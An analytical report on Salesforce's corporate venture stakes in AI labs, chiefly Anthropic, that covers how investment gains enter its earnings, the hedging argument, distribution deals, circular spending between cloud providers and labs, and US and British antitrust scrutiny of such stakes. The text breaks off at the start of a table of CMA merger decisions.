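# Salesforce Ventures and corporate investment in rival AI labs: incentives and industry structure

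## What Salesforce owns and how far it protects the company

Salesforce is an American company, founded in 1999, that sells customer relationship management software, which businesses use to keep track of their customers and run their sales, marketing and customer service. Clients rent the software, often paying a fee per employee, or "seat". Subscriptions and support bring in about 95% of revenue, which was $11.3 billion in the three months to July 2026. Salesforce also owns the workplace messaging service Slack and sells Agentforce, a product for building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks, such as answering a customer's complaint, with little human direction.

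Salesforce gets many of the models behind its AI products from AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models. These include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, has put the company's 2026 bill from Anthropic at $300 million. Salesforce also competes with Anthropic, because a business that can use Claude to handle customer queries may want fewer Salesforce user licenses. Salesforce has owned a small part of Anthropic since 2023.

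Salesforce owns a minority stake, which is less than half of a company and usually too little to control it. It bought the stake through Salesforce Ventures, its corporate venture capital arm. Corporate venture capital is investment in young companies by a company with its own products and customers, rather than by an independent fund. Salesforce is also a strategic investor, meaning one that does business with the company it backs as a customer, supplier or distributor, and it fills several of these roles.

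An operating company may buy shares in an AI lab, as well as its models, for several reasons. The shares may rise in value. Investors get an earlier and closer look at a technology than customers do, and a supplier has some reason to respond to an owner's requests. A stake can also be a first step towards buying the whole company. When Salesforce agreed in May 2026 to acquire the content-management firm Contentful for about $1.5 billion, it already held some of Contentful's shares. A minority stake costs less than a controlling one and keeps the young company's losses out of the investor's accounts, since a company generally has to include the full results only of businesses it controls.

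### The holdings

Salesforce Ventures dates from 2009 and, according to its *2025 Year in Review*, has since invested more than $6 billion in over 700 companies. Its AI investments were funded largely by a dedicated fund, which Salesforce enlarged to $1 billion. A year later, Salesforce announced that the fund had invested over $850 million in 35 companies, including Anthropic and Cohere. That is an average of roughly $24 million per company, a small amount for a business of Salesforce's size. The fund had invested the rest of its money by the end of 2025.

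Anthropic is the exception. Salesforce first invested in March 2023, in Anthropic's Series C round, and Salesforce Ventures' *Behind the Investment* (2026) reports that it joined every later round through the Series G in February 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s IPO filing means Salesforce’s early AI bet is about to become*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the first investment at roughly $50 million and the value of the whole stake at about $5 billion by June 2026.

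Salesforce owns about 0.5% of Anthropic, not the 1% sometimes cited. Its strategic portfolio stood at $11.3 billion at the end of July, and Salesforce put Anthropic's share of it at about 45%, or $5.1 billion. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so a 1% stake would have been worth $9.65 billion, or 85% of the portfolio.

The Next Web also puts the stake at two-thirds of the portfolio, but that figure divides June's $5 billion by a portfolio total from the end of April, before Salesforce had marked Anthropic up. The 45% figure is better, and is still a heavy concentration, up from 22% in January.

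The same article says the first $50 million grew "roughly 100-fold", but that compares the value of all the shares with the cost of only the first batch. Zoom, the video-call company, put about $51 million into the same Series C, and its stake was worth around $1.3 billion in June 2026, a 25-fold return. If Salesforce's first investment did about as well, most of its $5 billion must come from shares it bought later at higher prices. Salesforce does not publish the total it has paid, but a minimum can be estimated. Between the end of January and the end of July, the recorded value of the stake rose by about $3.4 billion, of which $3.0 billion was appreciation. The remaining $0.4 billion or so (rounding in the percentages allows anything from $0.3 billion to $0.6 billion) looks like new investment. On those figures, the return on the whole investment is at most about fifteenfold, which is still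 excellent.

Anthropic then went public at $83 per share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported on November 18 that the offer valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) notes that this figure is fully diluted, so it counts shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Scaling Salesforce's $5 billion by the rise from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion gives about $7.8 billion at the offer price. The true figure is probably a little lower, because some of the rise in the company's value came from new shares issued to others.

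Much less is public about Cohere, a Canadian lab that sells mainly to businesses, and Mistral, its French counterpart. Salesforce Ventures lists both as holdings but doesn't give a round, date or amount for either, and the AI fund's announcement gives no separate amount for Cohere. Salesforce's accounts show that at the end of July 2026 no private holding other than Anthropic exceeded 10% of the strategic portfolio, so each stake was on the books at no more than about $1.1 billion. Given the fund's average investment, both may well be far below that.

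### How a paper gain becomes profit

An unrealized gain is a rise in the recorded value of an investment that its owner has not sold. Under American accounting rules, such gains can count toward a company's reported profit, and for shares in a private company like Anthropic before its listing, they do so in jumps. Salesforce first records the shares at cost. It changes that figure only when the lab sells the same or similar shares at a new price, or when the shares lose enough value to require a write-down. After a sale, Salesforce re-estimates the value of its own shares from the new price, adjusting for any differences in the rights attached to them. The whole change in value goes into that quarter's profit, although Salesforce has received no cash.

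After Anthropic sold shares in its $65 billion funding round of May 2026, Salesforce marked up its stake by $2.7 billion in the quarter to July. Including smaller gains and write-downs on other investments, Salesforce (2026) reported net investment gains of $2,613 million, more than the $2,331 million of operating income from its entire software business.

Salesforce applies a 20.5% tax rate to its adjusted earnings, which exclude certain costs such as employees' stock pay. After tax at that rate, the gains were $2,077 million, or $2.53 a share across 821 million shares, out of total adjusted earnings of $5.90 a share. Under standard accounting, the gains contributed $2.43 of the $4.29 in earnings per share.

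Salesforce could therefore announce that adjusted earnings per share had risen 103% in a year. Without the investment gains, they rose 16%, from about $2.91 to $3.37. Even that overstates the business's growth, because operating income was flat and buybacks had reduced the number of shares by 15%.

The quarter to October was calmer. Salesforce had revenue of $11.63 billion and adjusted earnings of $4.14 a share, according to Wheatley's *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026). Net income was $2.03 billion, down 2.5% on the year, and standard earnings were $2.47 a share, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). In August Salesforce had forecast adjusted earnings of $3.42 to $3.44 a share, assuming no change in the value of its investments, so some of the surplus probably came from the portfolio.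 A rough estimate puts the investment gains at $0.3 billion to $0.4 billion before tax. An operating margin of 22.8% implies operating income of about $2.65 billion, which would leave a little under $1.8 billion after tax if interest costs and other income were the same as in the previous quarter. Gains of that size would fill the gap to $2.03 billion, though a different interest bill or tax charge would change the estimate.

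None of that can include the stock market listing, which came after the quarter had closed. The listing will affect results for the quarter ending in January 2027. At the offer price, the gain would be about $2.8 billion, or some $2.70 of adjusted earnings per share, when Salesforce has forecast only $3.39 to $3.41 for the whole quarter. Companies revalue publicly traded shares at the market price every quarter, so Salesforce's earnings will now rise and fall regularly with Anthropic's share price instead of jumping occasionally. If the stake is worth $7.8 billion, each 10% move in Anthropic's shares would shift Salesforce's adjusted earnings by about 75 cents a share.

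### The stake as a hedge

Salesforce's stakes in AI labs can be seen as a hedge, an investment meant to gain when something else its owner holds loses. The fear is that businesses will use AI models to do the work, or even to write the programs, for which they now pay software companies subscriptions. Investors call this the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", and Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce scoffs at SaaSpocalypse fears with a crushing earnings beat*, used the word in reporting Salesforce's August results. If the fear comes true, some of the money that leaves Salesforce will go to the labs, and Salesforce will get part of it back as a part-owner. Nobody knows which lab will win, so it makes sense to own pieces of several. The Next Web even argues that Salesforce benefits whether its own AI products or Anthropic's models capture more of the value.

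This argument is right about the direction of the effect, but the size is a problem. In late August 2026 the stock market valued Salesforce at about $200 billion. If competition from AI labs took away 10% of that, or $20 billion, a $5 billion stake would have to grow fivefold, to $25 billion, to make up the loss. More generally, if Salesforce is worth V and loses a fraction f of it, a stake worth s must multiply by 1 + fV/s. The table applies this formula to the stake's June value and to its value at the listing price, keeping Salesforce at $200 billion in both cases.

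| Value of stake at the start | Fall in Salesforce's value | Growth needed | Anthropic's valuation at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (June 2026) | 10% ($20 billion) | 5 times | $4.8 trillion |
| $7.8 billion (listing price) | 10% ($20 billion) | 3.6 times | $5.3 trillion |
| $7.8 billion, with 23.5% tax on the gain | 10% ($20 billion) | 4.4 times | $6.5 trillion |
| $7.8 billion | 30% ($60 billion) | 8.7 times | $13 trillion |

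The listing added roughly $2.8 billion to the stake, enough to cover only a 1.4% fall in Salesforce's own value. Two weeks later, on December 2, Salesforce's shares dropped more than 10% in after-hours trading, as Wheatley reported. At the August valuation, that is a loss of about $20 billion, more than twice the value of the whole Anthropic stake. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it isn't a clean test of the hedge, because a soft forecast for the next quarter disappointed investors and no particular lab was to blame.

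Owning stakes in several labs adds less protection than it seems to, because Anthropic accounts for 45% of the strategic portfolio, while Cohere and Mistral are each under 10%. If Mistral won and its stake grew tenfold from the highest value it could have had in July, Salesforce would gain about $10 billion, and it would gain much less from a more likely starting value. Salesforce Ventures does not name OpenAI among its holdings. If OpenAI took business from both Salesforce and Anthropic, the Anthropic stake, which is the main hedge, would lose value along with Salesforce's own business. If competition among the labs made models cheap, Anthropic's shares would also suffer, but Salesforce would pay less for a major input.

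Even a hedge that recovers only a few billion dollars is better than none, and few hedges cover a whole loss, but there is little sign that Salesforce tried to protect itself on a serious scale. To offset a 10% fall in its own value with a stake that only doubled, it would need to hold $20 billion of Anthropic, about two and a half times what it has. It had access to that much money. In 2026 it committed $25 billion, several times its Anthropic stake, to buying back its own shares, while its long-term debt rose from $10.4 billion to $39.3 billion in six months. Borrowing and buying back stock is the reverse of hedging, because it leaves each remaining shareholder more exposed to the company's fortunes.

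Anthropic's listing also weakens the argument. While Anthropic was private, ordinary Salesforce shareholders could not easily buy into it, and Salesforce's stake gave them a small indirect holding. Now anyone who worries that AI labs will take business from Salesforce can buy Anthropic shares directly, in whatever amount they choose.

In explaining its investment in Anthropic, Salesforce Ventures writes that it expected "durable value" to go at first to the developers of the underlying models, because deep research expertise keeps competitors out. It liked the founders' research record and Anthropic's focus on business customers, and it came to see the company's approach to safety as a selling point. Its explanation does not mention hedging. For the AI fund, Salesforce gave two aims, strong financial returns and early insight into the technology. Anthropic has plainly delivered the returns,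 at least on paper. The insight is harder to judge from outside, because nobody publishes the value of what an investor learns. Salesforce built Claude into Slack and made it the preferred model for Agentforce customers in regulated industries, but it could have done both as an ordinary customer.

The first of those reasons is close to a hedge. If value collects among the makers of models, less of it will go, at least for a while, to companies that sell applications built on top, and Salesforce is one of those. Besides investing, Salesforce Ventures says it has introduced Anthropic to executives at large companies, and that Coinbase, Barclays and Accenture are among those that became customers. Salesforce itself depends on selling to large companies like these. The introductions make its stake more valuable, but they may also bring forward the competition that the stake is supposed to insure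 against.

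## Distribution deals and circular spending, compared across investors

Salesforce and Anthropic are each a customer and a distributor of the other. Salesforce buys Anthropic's models, builds them into its own products and lets people use Salesforce from inside Claude. Anthropic runs its sales and much of its internal communication on Salesforce and Slack. Introductions to large customers are a small part of the business between the two companies.

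### Who pays whom

The largest publicly reported payment is for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Labs charge business customers per token. Benioff estimated on the All-In podcast that Salesforce would spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens in 2026, nearly all of it for coding, according to The Next Web's *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year* (2026). Neither company has confirmed the number in official disclosures. The same article puts Salesforce's total investment in Anthropic by then at more than $300 million. A year of model use may therefore cost Salesforce nearly as much as it had paid for its shares over three years.

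Salesforce also offers Claude to its own customers. Under a deal announced in October 2025 (Salesforce, 2025), banks and other regulated businesses use Claude in Agentforce through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. The traffic stays inside Salesforce's private network, which matters to banks that won't send client records elsewhere. Amazon, a far larger shareholder in Anthropic than Salesforce, supplies the computing and probably keeps part of the revenue.

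In August 2026, Salesforce and Anthropic announced Claudeforce, which expanded their arrangement in both directions (Salesforce, 2026). Claude became the default model in several Agentforce products and in Slack, where it runs the built-in assistant, Slackbot. A plugin named Salesforce in Claude lets sales staff work in Anthropic's interface, where Claude reads and updates their Salesforce records and reviews how deals are going, within the permissions that the customer's administrators have set. The plugin launched for pilot customers with 37 ready-made "skills" for jobs such as preparing for a meeting. The companies did not disclose a price.

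Salesforce is also Anthropic's preferred customer-management system, and Slack is its preferred messaging platform. The announcement doesn't include how much Anthropic pays, but the sum is probably small compared with the token bill. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees and spent $5,000 a year on Salesforce products for each, a generous assumption, it would pay $25 million a year.

### Control of customers and their data

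Salesforce's main source of leverage is that it stores data that AI assistants need. An assistant is of limited use to a salesperson without access to a client's contracts, complaints and past conversations, and many businesses keep those records in Salesforce and Slack.

In 2025 Salesforce tightened its control over access to Slack data. Outside programs request Slack messages through an application programming interface (API). The new API terms prohibit bulk exports, lasting copies or indexes, and the use of the data in large language models, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). The change affected companies such as Glean, which sells a tool that searches across all of a business's applications. Such tools usually copy messages into an index in advance and search the copy. Glean warned its customers that they could no longer add Slack data to its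 index, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025).

Outside AI products can still access Slack data. That October, Salesforce's *Slack Expands Platform to Power Secure, Context-Aware AI Apps and Agents* (2025) introduced a real-time search API and a server built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. Claude can use the server to read Slack channels and files. The restrictions therefore most affect products that keep their own copy of the data. Other products must go through Salesforce for each request, which lets Salesforce monitor the traffic, limit it or charge for it.

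Salesforce is starting to charge for AI agents' access to its software. In October 2026, The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace for New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce planned to make companies register outside AI agents, a step toward fees. By December, Salesforce's pricing distinguished agents that serve particular business teams from more autonomous ones that serve a whole enterprise. The autonomous agents will use up paid credits when they connect to Salesforce's MCP server, according to LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026). Benioff told analysts in August that agents' use of Salesforce applications had grown sixfold (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). If agents reduce the number of user licenses that businesses need, access fees could replace some of the lost revenue.

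The fees also show how little the stake changes Salesforce's incentives. Salesforce earns a full dollar, before tax, from each dollar of fees. It owns about 0.5% of Anthropic, so if a fee discourages someone from using Claude and costs Anthropic a dollar of profit, Salesforce's share of that loss is about half a cent.

### Why the leverage is limited

Salesforce is a small customer for Anthropic, even at $300 million a year. Spread evenly, its token bill is $75 million a quarter, or 0.4% of the $17.0 billion in revenue Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, which puts Salesforce's share over the first nine months at about 0.7%. Losing the account would be embarrassing for Anthropic, but a few days' growth would replace the revenue.

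Sales of Claude through Salesforce products come on top of this, and neither company publishes the figures. But Anthropic has other ways to reach the same businesses. More than 11,900 customers each brought it at least $100,000 of revenue over the previous twelve months. Many buy through cloud marketplaces, the online stores where Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other companies' software to their cloud customers. Marketplace sales accounted for 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $14.6 billion.

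Even that dependence seems to be easing. The marketplace share was 48% in the first half of the year and 44% over the first nine months, so it must have been around 40% in the third quarter. Most of the rest presumably comes from direct sales.

Salesforce's own products sometimes help Anthropic build direct relationships with customers. Slack Code, launched in August 2026, brings AI coding agents into shared Slack channels, but customers need their own access to each agent (Nuñez, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, 2026). Claude Tag lets Slack users assign work to Claude as they would to a colleague. It worried some Salesforce staff because it competes with Slackbot and Agentforce, according to Constantin (*Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor*, 2026). The worry is reasonable, because workers who get used to asking Claude for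 things can keep doing so after they leave Slack.

The Next Web's *Salesforce is putting Claude at the centre of its products* argues that with Claudeforce, Salesforce has agreed to become a component in another company's interface, after 25 years of insisting that business gets done in its own. The article defends the decision on the grounds that sales staff may start their day in a chat assistant whatever Salesforce does, and that Salesforce is better off being present there than being bypassed.

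The same reasoning applies to every popular assistant, and Salesforce has acted on it. On December 2, 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced ChatGPTforce with OpenAI. It lets ChatGPT users, of whom there are more than 1.2 billion a week, update Salesforce records by voice or hand ongoing work to "dots", OpenAI's personal agents. Dots can also join Slack channels. Marketers can send customers' purchase data to OpenAI to improve their advertising in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, it uses Salesforce and Slack across its business, and Salesforce is building more products on OpenAI's models and expanding its own use of ChatGPT. Wheatley notes that a similar integration with Microsoft's Copilot assistant came earlier.

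ChatGPTforce is a useful comparison because Salesforce Ventures doesn't list OpenAI among its holdings. The Next Web reports that Benioff has said Microsoft blocked Salesforce from investing in OpenAI. OpenAI still got much the same distribution as Anthropic. Claude does have some privileges, such as its default place in Slack. Salesforce's stake in Anthropic may have helped Claude get them, but the quality of the model could explain them equally well.

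Working with several labs helps Salesforce bargain over price, since it can move work from one model to another. It helps less if Salesforce threatens to shut a lab out, because the records stored in Salesforce belong to its customers, and a customer who prefers Claude would have reason to resent losing access to it.

### How circular spending works

Circular spending is an arrangement in which invested money returns to the investor as payment for its products. Suppose that a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, buys $10 billion of shares in a lab:

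1. The provider pays the lab $10 billion and receives the shares.
2. The lab spends $8 billion of the money on renting the provider's computers.
3. Supplying the computing costs the provider $4 billion, which leaves it a profit of $4 billion.

The provider has spent a net $6 billion on shares priced at $10 billion, in effect a 40% discount. In general, if it invests I, a fraction c of that returns as revenue, and the profit margin on that revenue is m, the net outlay is I(1 − cm). Here c is 0.8 and m is 0.5.

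The provider's accounts look even better because buying shares isn't an expense. The $10 billion never reduces its reported profit, while the $8 billion in sales counts as revenue and the $4 billion earned on those sales counts as profit. The provider may also record an unrealized gain on the shares later, as Salesforce did.

The size of the discount depends on what the lab would have done without the investment. If it would have rented half of that computing from the same provider anyway, only $4 billion of the revenue is due to the deal, so c is 0.4 and the net outlay rises to $8 billion. Outsiders can rarely observe c, which is one reason people disagree so much about circular deals.

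Salesforce is mostly the reverse case. It buys shares and tokens from Anthropic, and perhaps $25 million a year comes back as software revenue. In principle, its token spending could raise the value of its own stake, because investors price a lab partly on its revenue, but the effect is tiny. At the listing price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At that multiple, $300 million of token spending supports $6.6 billion of Anthropic's value, of which Salesforce owns about $33 million. That is far less than Salesforce spends on the tokens, so it presumably buys them for the coding help.

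### The larger investors

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to the company's final prospectus, as Lichtenberg reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). At the listing price, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion, each roughly 20 times Salesforce's. The percentages exclude promised shares, which the $1.5 trillion valuation includes. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%, but a cap on its stake prevents full conversion.

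Alongside its listing, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the chip companies AMD, Broadcom and Micron, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google bought about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom $1 billion, which leaves about $12.5 billion for the other four. Microsoft and Nvidia had already committed $5 billion and $10 billion respectively in late 2025, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). If both had paid in full at February's $380 billion valuation, they would have owned about 1.3% and 2.6%.

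Several of these companies also own parts of Anthropic's rivals. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, though later share sales have probably reduced that stake. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, part of it conditional, and $30 billion from Nvidia. Mistral's main corporate backer is ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking equipment, which took a stake of about 11% in September 2025. Nvidia and Salesforce have smaller stakes in Mistral.

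| Investor | Main AI labs held | Size of stake | What it sells to the lab | Competing products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral | About 0.5% of Anthropic; others undisclosed | Customer-management software, Slack | Agentforce, Slackbot |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | 14.6% of Anthropic; $50 billion announced for OpenAI | Computing and chips: at least $110 billion from Anthropic by April 2036 | Nova models |
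| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | Computing and chips: at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Gemini models |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | About 27% of OpenAI (October 2025); $5 billion committed to Anthropic, plus shares bought at the listing | Computing: at least $44.9 billion from Anthropic | Copilot |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Cohere | $30 billion announced for OpenAI; $10 billion committed to Anthropic, plus shares bought at the listing | Chips, largely through cloud providers | Nemotron models |

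Anthropic owes the three cloud providers the minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing, but it pays only as they deliver the capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The providers also earn fees when their customers buy Claude through a marketplace. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the provider's cut as a sales cost. Lichtenberg, citing Bloomberg, reports that these fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Marketplace sales in those months were about $7.8 billion, so the providers seem to keep at least a third of what customers pay.

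Nvidia's investment returns to it less directly because Anthropic rents many Nvidia chips from other companies. In November 2025, when Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips. Some of Nvidia's money can therefore pass through Anthropic and Microsoft before it returns as chip sales. In a more direct deal, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received AMD's chips and put them to use. The $2.5 billion AMD paid at the listing counts toward that total.

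### Inflated demand or ordinary supplier finance

The case against circular deals is that they make demand look bigger than it is and tie companies' fortunes together. When a supplier invests in a lab, the money comes back as sales, the sales help to justify higher share prices, and higher share prices make the next investment easier to finance. If the lab's customers then lose interest, the supplier loses on both its shares in the lab and its sales to it. Amazon has $161 billion of shares and at least $110 billion of future revenue depending on one company. Something similar happened around 2000, when telephone equipment makers such as Lucent lost heavily on loans to young telecom companies that had used the money to buy their equipment.

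Defenders can answer that suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. A lab needs computing power before it can earn revenue from it, and a chip company may be better placed than a bank to judge whether the lab will use the chips well. On this view, the arrangement is sound as long as outside customers pay for the final product.

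Anthropic's recent finances support the defenders' case. In June 2026, before the company published its accounts, PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Anthropic The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) described it as having deployed $126.8 billion of capital without generating any cumulative free cash flow. But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the accounts showed that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If investors' money had been paying most of the cloud bills, much more of it would be gone. Anthropic reported an $80.7 billion loss for those six months, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which cost it no cash.

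Circular spending also can't account for the full value of the contracts. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, so even if all of it came back to Amazon, Anthropic would need another $92 billion to meet its minimum commitment. Google has invested about $33 billion, which leaves a gap of $88 billion. That money has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

The critics have a stronger argument here, because the commitments depend on sales that Anthropic has yet to make. Zinner puts them at roughly $900 billion in total, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. At the third-quarter rate, revenue over the same period would be $68 billion, and Anthropic also has to pay staff and other costs. It can cover a shortfall for some time, since the listing added about $117 billion to its cash. A long slump would be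 harder to survive, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that these bills are fixed while customers can leave at any time.

Salesforce is already trying to spend less per task. Benioff wants a routing layer that would send difficult work to Claude and simpler work to smaller, cheaper models. An internal memo also sets monthly token budgets for sales, customer success and services staff, ranging from $100 to $1,000 a person depending on the job, according to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026). If other large customers do the same, Anthropic will need many more of them, or many more uses for its models, to fill the computing capacity it has promised to buy.

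## Antitrust scrutiny of stakes in AI labs

Antitrust authorities in the United States and Britain have looked into whether the stakes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold in AI labs weaken competition, even though none of the three owns a majority of Anthropic or OpenAI.

### How a small stake can soften competition

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) distinguishes a financial interest from corporate control. A financial interest is a claim on the lab's profits, and it changes the investor's incentives. A company that earns something when its customers leave for a rival it partly owns has less reason to keep its own prices low. Control, or weaker influence, can change the lab's behavior. Non-voting shares give an investor a financial interest with little influence, while a supplier that a lab can't do without may have influence without owning shares.

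The strength of the financial effect depends on the diversion ratio, the share of the customers lost by the investor who go to the lab. Suppose Salesforce raises the price of its AI agents and loses 100 customers, 20 of whom switch to Claude. The diversion ratio is 20%. If Anthropic keeps half of what it charges as profit, each customer that Salesforce loses brings Anthropic, on average, a profit of 10% of its price. Salesforce owns 0.5% of that profit. The investor's incentive to raise its own price, measured as a fraction of the lab's price, is therefore roughly:

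stake × diversion ratio × the lab's profit margin

| Stake | Incentive, as a share of the lab's price | On a $1,000 sale by the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Salesforce) | 0.05% | $0.50 |
| 14.6% (Amazon) | 1.46% | $14.60 |
| 100% (full takeover) | 10% | $100 |

The effect works like a small increase in the investor's costs, and companies usually pass on only part of such an increase to customers. The 20% and 50% are assumptions, but they hardly matter for Salesforce, because the figure would be only 0.25% even if every customer it lost went to Claude.

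When an investor can influence a lab's decisions, a small stake can do more harm than a large one. Suppose an investor can make a lab withdraw a product, which costs the lab $100 million in profit and brings the investor $30 million in new business. An investor that owned the whole lab would refuse, since it would lose $70 million overall. An investor with 14.6% would bear only $14.6 million of the lab's loss and gain $15.4 million overall, at the expense of the other shareholders. Those shareholders would have good reason to resist, and the lab's directors owe duties to the company as a whole. It is hard to know how much influence a given holding carries in practice, and O’Brien (2019) called the state of knowledge on this point unsettled in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*.

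The formula also treats the investor and the lab only as rivals, but Salesforce is a customer of Anthropic too. *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation* models companies that own passive stakes in their supplier, and finds that such stakes raise the prices those companies charge. If a Salesforce competitor also builds on Claude, Salesforce still earns a little, through its stake in Anthropic, from a customer who leaves for that competitor. With a 0.5% stake, this effect is tiny as well.

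For cloud providers, contracts with AI labs can matter more than shares in them. Suppose Amazon loses a customer for its Nova models, and there is the same 20% chance that the customer turns to Claude. If the customer buys Claude through Amazon's marketplace and Amazon keeps a third of the price, its expected fee is 6.7% of that price before costs, more than four times what it can expect from its shares.

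The calculation also omits what an investor learns about a rival, whether the investor stops developing a competing product, and which customers it serves first when computing capacity is scarce. It doesn't account for the possibility that the lab would be a weaker competitor, or wouldn't exist, without the investor's money.

### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began examining corporate investments in AI labs in January 2024 through a 6(b) study, which can compel companies to supply information without accusing them of wrongdoing. The FTC sent orders to five companies about the three largest partnerships known at the time (Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic), but did not study Salesforce.

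FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to press reports and company statements. Staff removed many names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often learn only that "at least one" partnership contained a particular term.

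The providers had rights to revenue as well as shares, and some contracts gave them part of what the lab earned from direct sales to customers. At least one provider could consult with the lab's management and received advance notice of important decisions. One lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first.

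The contracts also committed the labs to circular spending, in which they used investment money to buy the investor's cloud services. Internal documents suggest that the investments and cloud contracts were linked, although at least one provider had said publicly that it decided on them separately. One provider listed the chance to win a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it could resell the computers, or use them itself, if the lab failed to pay.

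The partners also shared a great deal of knowledge. Labs got discounted computing and engineering help, while providers got access to model designs and training methods. At least one provider saw weekly figures on its partner's revenue. At least one partnership placed employees inside the other company, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical know-how. One provider planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Labs and providers also designed chips together, which gave the providers early knowledge of what future models would need.

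Two of the internal documents suggest opposite effects on competition. One provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough, which suggests that the deal would eventually add a competitor. In the other document, a provider's executives agreed at a meeting that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab. This is a direct example of a stake reducing an investor's own efforts, an effect that a formula about prices would not measure.

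Staff then set out three concerns:

- **Access to computing and talent.** A provider might favor its partner over other labs when chips are scarce. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing.
- **The cost of switching.** Spending commitments and exclusivity clauses can tie a lab to one cloud, as can software written for a particular chip. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began.
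- **Sensitive information.** A provider could use what it learns about a lab's technology, finances and customers to build competing products.

The staff wrote that they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law, and that measuring the effect on competition would take evidence from companies outside the study.

The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to publish the report, but Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the section on the three concerns. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he also wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the largest technology companies, and that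 the FTC had to prevent those companies from controlling AI developers to protect their dominance. President Trump made him FTC chairman a few days later.

Ferguson was right that the evidence could not show harm to the market, but later disclosures support some of the staff's worries. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic says in its prospectus that cloud providers have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" on their platforms. Anthropic also warns that they may put other customers' computing needs first, including those of competitors they have invested in. The worry about lock-in now looks weaker because Anthropic buys computing from all three large clouds, though it has committed itself to each for years ahead.

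FTC staff left several questions open, including how cloud providers pass information between their investment, cloud and AI teams, and whether they steer cloud customers toward their own models. A similar question about steering applies to Salesforce, because it chooses the default model in its products and could favor a lab it partly owns, though it also works with OpenAI.

### British merger reviews

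Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked the narrower legal question of whether any of these partnerships counted as a merger. Under British law, a merger can involve much less than a takeover. The lowest level of control that qualifies is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. An investor can acquire it through votes or a board seat, and sometimes through supply contracts or the company's financial dependence. The next levels are de facto control and full legal control. For a deal to qualify, the target's British sales or the companies' combined market share must also be large enough.

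| Partnership | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | Not a merger: too little influence |
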